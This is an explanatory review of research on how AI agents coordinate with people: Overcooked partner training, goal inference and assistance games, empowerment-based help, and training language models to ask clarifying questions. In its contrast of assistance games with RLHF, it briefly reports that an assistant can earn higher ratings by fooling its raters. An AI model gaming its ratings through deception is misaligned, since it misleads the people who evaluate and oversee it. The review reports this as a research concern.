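*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies this to Hanabi. The researchers train a clone on recorded human play, generate games in which each player searches with a different λ to represent different skill levels, and train a model on those games. They then train an agent to play well with that model, penalising it for straying from the original clone. Because the clone never changes, the agent cannot develop conventions that people don't share, but it will also inherit any gaps in the recordings.

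### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues had raised the possibility that self-play might push an agent towards general habits that people share if it had to cook in arbitrary kitchens, which would undercut their own case for human data. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their generator can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and the agent plays in them with a copy of itself for 3 billion steps. A habit like "walk to the third cell from the left" is useless when the pot is in a different place in each kitchen, so the agent has to learn something about the task instead.

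Eighty people tested the agent in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had trained in those two kitchens with a partly random partner. People still rated the agent a better partner than E3T, and it collided with them least. In tests without people in another 100 generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero.

Training in many kitchens does not fully remove private conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes a simpler game in which two agents must meet at the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play across many layouts handled new goal positions, but they scored lower with new partners. In the ring kitchen, too, some of these agents tended to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

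The researchers therefore trained six such agents, froze copies of them at early, middle and late stages, and used these copies as training partners for a new agent that also practised in many kitchens. Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine the two kinds of variety by adding random partners to their method, but the score with unfamiliar partners dropped from about 131 to 28. The newer method also trains the agent to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move. In tests with 73 human players, the agent scored higher than five rivals, including Jha and colleagues' agent, and people rated it the most adaptable.

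### Partners made to order

Kang and colleagues vary the training partners within a single kitchen by penalising certain states. A partner loses points for coming close to a chosen state, such as standing at a particular spot with an onion, and has to find another way to make soup. Different penalties produce different routes and divisions of labour. The method gradually stops penalising states that the task requires, like picking up a plate, because partners that avoided them would be of little use. The main agent trains half the time with these partners and half with a copy of itself, and is never told which states its partner is penalised for.

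These are the average scores in two kitchens, with a copy and with agents from separate training runs of the same method:

| Training method | Ring, copy | Ring, stranger | Counter Circuit, copy | Counter Circuit, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 287 | 41 | 158 | 32 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 159 | 166 | 103 | 107 |
| Self-play across many kitchens | 203 | 175 | 82 | 52 |
| Partners with penalised states | 333 | 316 | 246 | 168 |

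The new agent also scored highest with 40 human players in all five standard kitchens, and collided with them least. On this evidence, an agent does not have to give up skill to work better with strangers. The rankings of the older methods are less certain. Over four kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 160 with strangers, compared with 132 for training across kitchens, whereas Jha and colleagues had found training across kitchens better. Differences in implementation may explain some of this disagreement.

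These artificial partners don't have to resemble people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) instead gives training partners limits on perception and movement taken from research on human physiology. The partners behave broadly like real players but vary less. Agents trained with them perform as well as the strongest alternatives when paired with other agents, but the researchers have not yet run their planned study with people.

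### When an agent keeps track of its partner

If the partners are the cause, an agent that meets varied partners should learn to tell them apart. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for this ability inside the agents' networks. They trained agents whose memory carries over from step to step, and rewarded them only for the task. The partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. Unusually, the agent could decide which of these two jobs its partner did.

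The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The classifiers did no better than chance at the start of a game, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths, soup production recovered as the agent reassigned the work, even though no one had programmed the agent to model its partner.

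An agent that met the same range of partners but could not assign them jobs stored much less about their speeds. It stored even less than an agent that had trained with a single partner it could assign jobs to. This counts against the simplest version of the training-partner view, in which a variety of partners is enough. The agent kept track of differences between partners when those differences affected its own best choice, as an account based on reward would also predict.

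The experiment also tested only a narrow kind of partner. The partners differed in speed but had no preferences of their own, and no humans took part. Knowing that a partner is slow at serving soup is useful, but it is quite different from knowing what the partner wants.

### Working with people or around them

Strouse and colleagues' results suggest that their agent does well with many kinds of people partly by learning not to depend on any of them. With an untrained partner that moved more or less at random, the agent still helped to deliver 8.6 soups per game, compared with 10.6 with the simulated human, so much of its success must come from its own cooking. Training with a pool in which a third of the partners are beginners rewards this self-reliance. Some participants noticed similar independence in the various partners they played with, and one disliked those that would not let people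 hand them tomatoes and plates.

The relay of onions across the counter shows when a mixed pool would teach an agent to accept or offer help. Suppose again that cooking alone yields 4 soups and a successful relay 6. The agent can test its partner by leaving out an onion and watching what happens, at a cost of half a soup. If a fraction q of the pool joins in, testing pays when

6q + 4(1 − q) − 0.5 > 4, which means q > 0.25.

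If fewer than a quarter of the partners pick up onions, the best policy ignores the counter, however much the partners differ in other ways. Partners trained by self-play may all have stopped using the relay before they entered the pool. Yu and colleagues' results fit this account. Their pool included partners with unusual incentives to handle onions, and in Counter Circuit the resulting agent exchanged more onions with people across the counter than competing agents did.

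Self-reliance cannot explain scores in the kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone, because an agent there has to work with its partner to score at all. Kang and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with strangers in that kitchen from 10 to 140, and that their own method raised it to 160. Varied partners had clearly taught these agents to coordinate. Even so, a cook who keeps the counter stocked with onions and dishes can do well there without knowing what the other cook intends.

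Measures of courtesy are ambiguous in the same way. Jha and colleagues observed that their agent was good at getting out of people's way, sometimes lowering the score. People liked this, but an agent could do it by treating them as moving obstacles. Jha and colleagues also warn that a high score can come from an agent that completes the task effectively on its own. A more direct test is how the agents respond when a person openly offers to cooperate.

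*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* comes closest to showing what such an agent has learned about its partner. Its agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and its internal estimate of their skill loosely matched the experience they reported. With a weak partner, it put its onion in the pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would cook. With a strong partner, it used the nearest pot and left the other for its partner to fill. The agent adapted to its partner, but the researchers say the network captures a partner's broad skill level rather than the specific intention behind an action.

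Yu and colleagues' tomato kitchen is the clearest case of an agent following a person's plan, but the game's rules also penalized ignoring the plan, because a mixed soup was worth nothing. If mixed soups had been worth something, the same training would have given the agent much less incentive to match the person's choice of vegetable.

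## The view that the machine must infer the person's goal

Some researchers would have the agent treat a person's goal as hidden, estimate it from what the person does, and use that estimate to choose how to help. They would not rely on the reward or the training partners to make the agent follow the person's plan. On this view, the agent that walks past the onions has no running estimate of what its partner is trying to achieve.

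### Working backwards from a move

A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions will reach it. Inverse planning, which the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum described in 2009, starts with the actions and works back to the goal. After seeing a person take action a, the machine updates its belief in each possible goal g:

P(g | a) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g)

P(g) is the prior, the probability the machine assigned to the goal before the move. P(a | g) is the probability that someone with that goal would make the move. The machine multiplies the two for every goal and rescales the products to add up to 1. The results are the posterior, the updated probabilities of the goals.

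To fill in P(a | g), the machine needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the softmax rule:

P(a | g) = exp(β × Q(a, g)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q(b, g))

Q(a, g) measures how well action a serves goal g, and the sum runs over all the actions b that the person could have taken. The number β sets how reliably people pick the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost never make a mistake.

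Suppose a cook stands between the onions and the tomatoes, and the machine thinks onion soup and tomato soup equally likely. For someone making tomato soup, a step towards the tomatoes is worth 1 more than a step towards the onions, and for someone making onion soup it is worth 1 less. With β at 1, the tomato cook steps towards the tomatoes with probability 0.731 and the onion cook does so with probability 0.269. One such step raises the machine's belief in tomato soup from 0.5 to 0.731. A second raises it to

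0.731² / (0.731² + 0.269²) = 0.881

Whether the machine should now fetch tomatoes depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If correct help scores 1 and wrong help scores −3, helping scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that the guess is right. This average is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. It is −0.08 after the first step and 0.52 after the second, so the machine should wait until after the second step to help. An onlooker who saw only the first step might think the machine was ignoring the cook.

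Watching does not help when the goals begin with the same actions. If both soups start with fetching a dish, that action is equally probable under either goal and the posterior stays at 0.5. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) argues that passive observers often stay uncertain for much of an interaction for this reason. Its robots influence people to reveal their goals, using "critical decision points", where a person's next actions would clearly separate one goal from another. A kitchen robot might bring the dish, which is useful for either soup and leaves the cook to head for one vegetable or the other.

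### A reward that only the person knows

Inverse planning gives the machine a belief about the person's goal, but the machine must still decide how to act on it. The assistance game treats inferring the goal and acting on it as one problem. In this model of help, both parties share one reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trace the model to a 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues and a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

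The game begins with a random draw of a starting state s₁ and of θ, the reward parameters, which encode the person's goal. At each step t the human takes an action a_H, the machine takes an action a_R, and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The two actions then determine the chances of each next state. The human's policy, π_H(a_H | s, θ), can use θ. The machine's policy, π_R(a_R | h), can use only the history h of past states and actions. The aim is to maximise the expected return

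J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

The machine's reward thus depends on a goal it cannot see, and the history is its only evidence. In the soup example, a machine that had to commit at once would lose 1 on average by guessing, so it would do nothing and earn 0. If it watches two steps first, they point the same way about 61% of the time, and it can then help. Otherwise it is back at even odds and leaves the cook alone. This earns

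0.534 × 1 − 0.072 × 3 = 0.32

on average, so watching pays if it costs less than that. Watching only one step would be worth nothing, because the machine would hold back whichever way the cook went. A machine that was certain of the goal from the start would also gain nothing by watching.

Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chat assistants on people's ratings of their answers. An assistant trained this way can earn higher ratings by fooling the raters, and ratings of single answers give it little reason to stay uncertain about what the user wants. In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on the person's actual goal.

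The designer no longer has to guess what a particular person wants, but must supply a realistic range of goals for training and a way to score the result under each.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

Earlier experiments with assistance games used small grids and fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human sees the plan of the house. The human and the assistant can both walk around a space of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, placing and breaking blocks. Both gain 1 point for a block that brings the structure closer to the plan and lose 1 for a wrong block. The plans come from houses people built in an earlier study, with separate sets for training and testing.

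The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but was almost useless without it. Laidlaw and colleagues blame the noise in its reward, which also depends on what the human does and can be negative even after a sensible guess. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to build little or nothing. Similarly, the agent that gave up passing onions did so because its first attempts went badly.

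PPO had to learn what the human wanted and how to help from the same noisy signal. The new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates these two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates how well the game will go. AssistanceZero's network also predicts which type of block belongs in each cell of the house and what the human will do next. During training, the algorithm corrects the block predictions against the real plan and the action predictions against what the human actually did. The search uses both to simulate the consequences of each possible move.

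Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants over 1,000 games with a simulated human that imitated recorded players:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

These results are evidence that inferring a person's goal can be a separate problem from reward and experience. PPO's reward depended on the human's goal, and its training covered many different houses, but it did not learn to help. Training PPO to predict the plan as well did not solve the problem, and the best version of PPO did not use that extra training. The prediction became useful when AssistanceZero planned with it. Without memory, AssistanceZero made no net contribution to the house, as one would expect if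 its help depended on what it had watched the human do.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others that were wrong in the same way.

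The study was small, and its setting made goals unusually easy to infer because each participant had a complete, unchanging plan on the screen and every block they placed was evidence of it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with messages as actions and a hidden description of the user's task, but they have not yet tried it.

### How much is an inferred intention worth?

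Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, built a smaller system in which the value of inference is easier to isolate. A simulated human and an AI agent move around a maze with nine jobs to finish. Each job earns 100 points and each step costs 2. The agent sees where the human goes but not which action the human chose, and in this maze a move sometimes slips sideways. It therefore updates its belief p(j) that the human is heading for job j by summing over the possible actions:

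new p(j) ∝ p(j) × Σ_a P(s′ | s, a) × π_H(a | s, j)

Here s and s′ are the human's old and new positions. Instead of using softmax, the model of the human assigns a probability of 92.5% to the best action and 2.5% to each of the other three. When the human finishes a job, the agent stops relying on the old evidence and simulates which job the human is likely to choose next.

The agent's belief state consists of both positions, the list of finished jobs and the probabilities for the human's next job. Lin and colleagues trained a neural network to choose actions from this whole state, so that the agent could plan around its uncertainty. They compared it with simpler agents, including one that treated the likeliest job as certain. They also varied what the agents knew:

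| Agent | Told the true intention | Infers it | Has no information about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with the full belief state | 776.07 | 775.21 | 773.42 |
| Treats its best guess as certain | 768.74 | 763.13 | 754.47 |

The planner scored highest, but inferring the intention added only 1.79 points to its score, less than the penalty for one step. Even with no information about the human's intention, it beat the best-guess agent that was given the true intention, so most of its advantage must have come from better planning. A mistake about the human's next job probably does little harm here, since another job is usually nearby. But in Minecraft, an assistant with no information about the plan will often place the wrong block.

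No people took part in these tests. Lin and colleagues did vary how rational the simulated human was, and their agent kept its lead as the human became more erratic. But people can also depart from a model in ways that are not random.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The softmax rule assumes that people follow a sensible plan but make random mistakes. Suppose the machine in the soup example assumes that β is 2. A single step towards the tomatoes then raises its belief to 0.881, and it acts. If the cook's true β is 0.5, the step points to the right soup only 62% of the time, and helping loses 0.51 on average. The opposite mistake does less harm, because a machine that assumed 0.5 for a cook whose β was 2 would wait for three steps when one would have been enough.

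Consecutive steps may also provide less evidence than the formula assumes. If a cook who has started walking one way just keeps going, the second step provides no new evidence, but the machine will still raise its belief from 0.731 to 0.881 and help too early.

The problem is worse when the person's actual goal is missing from the machine's list of candidates. Suppose the cook is going to throw the tomatoes away, but the machine's list contains only the two soups. Every step the cook takes towards the tomatoes raises its estimate that the goal is tomato soup, and further observation can't lead it to the right answer. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give both problems as reasons for assistants to avoid inferring goals at all, since people may not act as the model expects and the set of candidate goals may be incorrect.

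Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much such models can differ from real people. Two of their eight simulated humans were trained to build as well as they could, one of them with an approximation of the softmax rule. After five minutes these two had completed 96% and 97% of the house, while real people had completed 42%. A model that only imitated people was too slow, at 17%. Three versions of piKL, which combines imitation with search, came closest, at 40%, 42% and 44%. Assistants trained with the two rational models performed worst when the researchers tested every assistant with all eight simulated humans.

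The better models needed only 18 recorded games from five people. Goal inference therefore does not require a perfect theory of human behaviour, but it seems to need some data on how people do the task. Carroll and colleagues reached the same conclusion about training partners.

### When the goal moves

The assistance game draws the person's goal, θ, once at the start and never changes it, but people change their minds. In the soup example, if the cook takes ten steps towards the tomatoes and then decides on onion soup, the machine needs to see twelve steps towards the onions before it is confident enough to help with the new soup.

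A designer can fix this by allowing for a change of mind. If the model includes a 10% chance before each step that the cook has switched soups, the probability it gives to either soup never rises above 0.94, however long the cook keeps going one way. Three steps in the other direction are then enough to bring the other soup's probability past the 0.75 threshold. Lin and colleagues' agent handles one kind of change by making a new prediction whenever the human finishes a job.

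Someone with no settled goal is harder to help. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, point out that people may not know their own goals and may not have consistent preferences. A cook may decide what to make only after seeing what is within reach. If the machine guesses tomato soup and puts tomatoes on the counter, the cook may well make it. The guess will then look correct, but an observer cannot tell whether the machine discovered the goal or caused it.

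### Knowing a goal and wanting to help

Even a correct inference leaves open what the machine will do with it. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, make this explicit. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of an agent choosing actions for reward. In their social version, robot i receives

R_i = reward for its own goal + χ × (estimated reward of robot j) − cost of the action

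The robot estimates its partner's goal by inverse planning. It helps the partner if χ, the weight on the partner's estimated payoff, is positive, and hinders the partner if χ is negative. This is close to the formula for social value orientation, except that the robot estimates the partner's payoff instead of getting it from the game.

The estimates can be nested. At level 1, a robot assumes that the other robot cares only about its own physical goal. At level 2, it considers that the other may be trying to help or hinder it. In one scenario, a yellow robot wants to water a tree, and a red robot carries the yellow robot's watering can to the tree. At level 1, the yellow robot follows the red robot around. At level 2, it recognises the help and goes to meet the red robot on the way. If the red robot blocks it instead, the level 1 yellow robot keeps trying to move the same can, while the level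 2 yellow robot switches to a heavier can that the red robot isn't guarding.

Twelve people watched ten videos of such scenes and judged how much each robot was helping or hindering the other. In the submitted draft of *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with these judgements, compared with 0.81 for an earlier inverse planning model. The nested reasoning improved on a method that already matched people's judgements fairly well. The tests involved only pairs of simulated robots, and the model assumed that both planned optimally.

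The robot that blocks its partner has to infer the partner's goal just as the helper does, so inferring goals does not by itself make a machine considerate. It also does not provide the reciprocity that a fixed social value orientation lacks, unless the designer makes χ depend on the partner's estimated χ. The framework allows this, but Tejwani and colleagues tested only fixed weights.

An assistance game leaves out reciprocity because the machine has no interests of its own, and so never has a favour to return or a reason to withhold help. That may suit an assistant, since people expect less repayment in unequal relationships, but much less so a negotiating partner or a rival for scarce resources.

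### Helping without guessing

Some researchers would avoid the problems of inference by giving people more ability to reach whatever goals they have. The usual measure is empowerment, the amount of influence a person's actions have over what happens next. Myers and colleagues use a version called effective empowerment, which adds up, over time, the mutual information

I(a_H; s⁺)

between the person's action a_H and a later state s⁺. This is the number of bits that the action reveals about the later state. If someone is equally likely to walk in any of four directions, and each leads to a different place, the value is 2 bits. If crates block every direction, it is 0. An assistant that clears the crates raises the person's empowerment without knowing where they want to go. Du and colleagues tested this idea with an assistant that received no information about the human's goal.

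Myers and colleagues proved that higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward if the person can reach every state, the machine looks far enough ahead, and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states. The guarantee covers the average over those goals, so it provides little information about the one goal a particular person has.

They also trained an empowering agent in three *Overcooked* kitchens with a simulated partner that imitated human play. It scored higher in all three than an agent that inferred the partner's reward (72.0 to 60.3, 8.4 to 6.0 and 91.3 to 39.2). This was a weak test of inference, though, because an assistant that moved at random scored 69.3 in the last kitchen, well above the inferring agent. The empowering agent's behavior was more revealing, because it followed its partner's lead without estimating a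 goal. In the ring kitchen, it waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Predictable code gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. The method creates training examples from finished programs, using a language model to estimate how likely each piece of code was, given the code before it. It keeps the longest continuation whose probability stays above a chosen threshold and trains the assistant to suggest only that continuation.

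Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same small model, whose suggestions the researchers had cut to 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Fourteen said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained version's, and they later deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained one. The trained assistant also interrupted less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which have clearer goals than most software work.

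The method still depends on predicting the person, even though it does not name a goal. Its threshold works like the 0.75 in the soup example, so the assistant acts when the next move is obvious and otherwise leaves it to the human. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a roughly similar assistant in Minecraft that built only when it was confident of the human's next action. It reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 240, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179. This kind of help may be enough for a programmer who wants to make the decisions, but in Minecraft it left the human to build most of the house.

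Keeping options open can also conflict with what a person wants. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday destination after having a child. An assistant that maximised the family's options might discourage them from having a child.

Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with movable boxes. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, compared with a reference assistant such as one that acted at random. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same. An assistance game with a single human has a similar gap, because its reward need not include anyone else's goals.

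*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) raises the more basic objection that influence may have nothing to do with any goal a person has. For example, one control panel might have ten switches for coloured lamps, and another a single switch that chooses between onion soup and tomato soup. The lamps can form 1,024 patterns, which gives 10 bits of empowerment, while the soup switch gives 1 bit. An assistant that maximised empowerment would install the lamps even for a cook who wanted soup.

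Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that a machine can learn a person's goal perfectly while the person never reaches it. If someone swapped the labels on the soup switch, an observer who knew about the swap could still tell from each result which soup the cook had wanted, but the cook would always get the other soup. They therefore seek guarantees from a third quantity, the probability that a person would attain each possible goal if they pursued it. In simulations with random environments, the measures agreed on the best situation for the person only about half the time.

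*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases the machine's objective on people's ability to attain whatever they might want, combined fairly across people and over time. The machine would not have to infer which goal a person holds, but it would still need to predict how that person would pursue each possible goal. A wrong model of human behaviour could therefore cause errors, as it does in goal inference.

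## The view that the machine should ask

The kitchen agent has to infer its partner's intentions from the partner's moves because the two cannot talk, but an assistant that shares a language with its user can ask. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes "book me a flight next week". The assistant cannot reliably infer the departure airport, the budget or the day, but it can settle each with a short question. People who favour asking think that it is usually the most direct way to learn a person's goal, and that assistants ask too little because of how developers train them.

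### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs 1, and a question costs 0.2 in time and attention. If the assistant's best guess is right with probability p, answering at once earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking first earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Asking is therefore better when

0.8 > 2p − 1, which means p < 0.9.

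If a system scores 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.8 for asking what the person meant, whether it should ask depends on its confidence. When a request has two equally likely readings, guessing scores 0 on average, so asking is better. When the system is 95% confident in one reading, answering directly scores 0.9 on average, so asking would lower the score by 0.1.

The threshold for asking depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer is worth −3, perhaps because the ticket is non-refundable, the assistant should ask whenever its confidence, p, is below 0.95. But if the user can correct a bad draft and still get what they wanted, and correcting it subtracts 0.3, a wrong guess is still worth 0.7, and the assistant should ask only when p is below a third. The case for asking is much stronger for bookings and payments than for a paragraph that the user can send back.

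A reply may also leave the assistant unsure. A question is worth asking only if the reply raises the assistant's confidence by more than 10 percentage points. An assistant that starts at 60%, asks something vague and ends at 65% would have done better to guess. It therefore needs to estimate how likely its current guess is to be right and how much a particular question would improve that guess. Goal inference can help with the first estimate.

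### How training came to favour guessing

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that training assistants on ratings of single replies discourages questions, because the benefit of a question appears only later in the conversation. If a rater gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a question always scores 0, so a guess has a higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right.

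In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words but didn't specify the details. One candidate reply gave code that converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, without checking that the user wanted this. The other asked about the details first. A language model that judged helpfulness rated the reply with code higher. Both replies scored zero for correct code, because the first reply's code was wrong and the second had none.

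Rewarding only the completed task should help, because good questions lead to better results. But the reward comes late and, at first, rarely. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same request several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, none gets any credit, including one that asked the right question and then got the booking wrong. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, all five attempts will fail in 77% of groups of five. Kong and colleagues found that early in training, 31% to 81% of groups had no variation in outcome, depending on the model and the benchmark.

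In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained an assistant to answer questions about financial tables. Some questions left out a necessary detail, such as the year. When they rewarded only the accuracy of its final answers, the assistant asked for clarification on 8.7% of these ambiguous questions, although a simulated user was ready to supply the missing detail. The model had never asked anything before this training, so it had few chances to learn that asking worked. The agent that stopped passing onions had much the same problem.

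Even successful training on long tasks may do little to improve the decision to ask. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. The trained model completed more tasks, but when both versions faced the same situation, it chose the better next step in only 46.8% of coding cases and 42.8% of cases in a grid game. After the researchers inserted an error, the trained model did better in 67.3% of coding cases and 65.7% of grid game cases. Its advantage also appeared late in a task, and shrank or reversed when the researchers allowed only a few steps.

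So this training mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes. The tasks did not involve asking a user anything, so the result is indirect evidence about clarifying questions. But an agent rewarded for repairing mistakes has less incentive to learn to ask questions that would prevent them. Repairing mistakes afterward may be acceptable for code that the agent can rerun, but not for a payment. Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the number of steps allowed during training.

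### Rewarding the conversation that follows

*CollabLLM* keeps the idea of scoring each reply but looks further ahead. After a candidate reply, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user for the next few turns, and the method scores the conversation that results:

score = success at the task − penalty for length + rating for engagement

The reply's reward is an average over simulated continuations. In the text-file example, the question now gets the higher reward, because the simulated user's answer leads to code that works.

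Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in this way and compared it with the same model untrained and with a version instructed to ask questions. Compared with the instructed version, which was the stronger baseline, one trained model raised the pass rate on coding problems from 11.0% to 13.0% and accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%. For documents, a score for similarity to the intended article rose from 35.0 to 36.8. The 18.5% average improvement they report is relative, so it sounds larger than these gains of about two to four points.

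On a set of reading questions from outside its training, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. It also answered fewer of the clear questions directly, 72% instead of 90%. The model became better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but also more likely to ask in general.

### Rewarding what a reply reveals

*InfoPO* gives credit to individual turns. It compares the probability of the assistant's next action with and without the user's reply:

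reward = log P(next action | reply) − log P(next action | reply blanked out)

The actual method averages this over the pieces of text that make up the action. Suppose the user's answer, "Friday", raises the probability of searching for Friday flights from 0.1 to 0.8. The reward is then log 8, or about 2.1. If the assistant was going to search for Friday flights anyway, the reward is 0. A useful question can now earn credit even if the booking later fails. The method relies more on this reward when the attempts in a group have more similar outcomes.

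With Qwen2.5-7B, InfoPO averaged 0.455 over 13 scores, compared with 0.410 for the best rival training method. With Qwen3-4B, the averages were 0.481 and 0.416. The reward for completing the task was still essential. Without it, the averages dropped to 0.312 and 0.319, and the second is slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.326.

One weakness of this reward is that a reply can change the assistant's next action without improving it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead reward a question for increasing the probability that a model assigns to the user's true goal. They trained a separate model, with only 1.7 billion parameters, to monitor an agent and interrupt with questions. The simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, so asking for "more information" earned little reward.

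In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, this questioner raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained questioner several times its size lowered the average to 23.0%. Rewarding questions that a language-model judge rated highly also reduced one agent's success rate to 13.2%, from the 15.4% it achieved with no questions.

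The same agent completed 17.8% of tasks with the trained questioner and 18% when the researchers told it everything the user wanted. Asking questions therefore recovered nearly all the success lost to missing information. But even with full information, the agent failed 82% of the tasks, so most of its failures had other causes.

Li and colleagues use separate rewards for how to ask and when. For how, they measure how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A frozen copy of the model makes this estimate, so the standard doesn't shift as the assistant learns. For when, the assistant gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question, and gets no bonus for answering one directly. These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B, where the answer score measures overlap with the correct answer:

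| Rewards used in training | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Accuracy and information gained | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Accuracy and timing | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

An untrained version that could choose between asking and answering scored 0.481, and it asked more often when the question was clear than when it was ambiguous. The training helped, though the figures come from a single run of each version.

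Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the assistant asks about 26% of the clear ones, about six in ten of its clarifying questions will be unnecessary. Out of 1,000 questions, it would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. Under the penalties used earlier, asking would still be better overall, because the unnecessary questions would subtract about 44 and the useful ones would add about 112 if the alternative was a guess at even odds. A user might still find the unnecessary questions tiresome.

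### Comparing asking with going ahead

Accurate information about a person can be useless for a particular decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers may reveal a lot about them but cannot help with the choice. If four airlines were equally likely to be the favourite, the answer would provide 2 bits of information. Asking whether the user must arrive before noon provides at most 1 bit, but can settle which flight to book.

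CLEAT therefore measures what a question adds to the result. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, it runs the assistant several times after a particular question and several times without it:

value of asking = average result after asking − average result after going ahead

If the assistant picks the right flight half the time without help, the airline question is worth 0 and the deadline question is worth up to 0.5, before subtracting any penalty for asking. This calculation applies the asking rule with measured results instead of assumed probabilities. A small additional model learns to predict these values and decides whether to ask.

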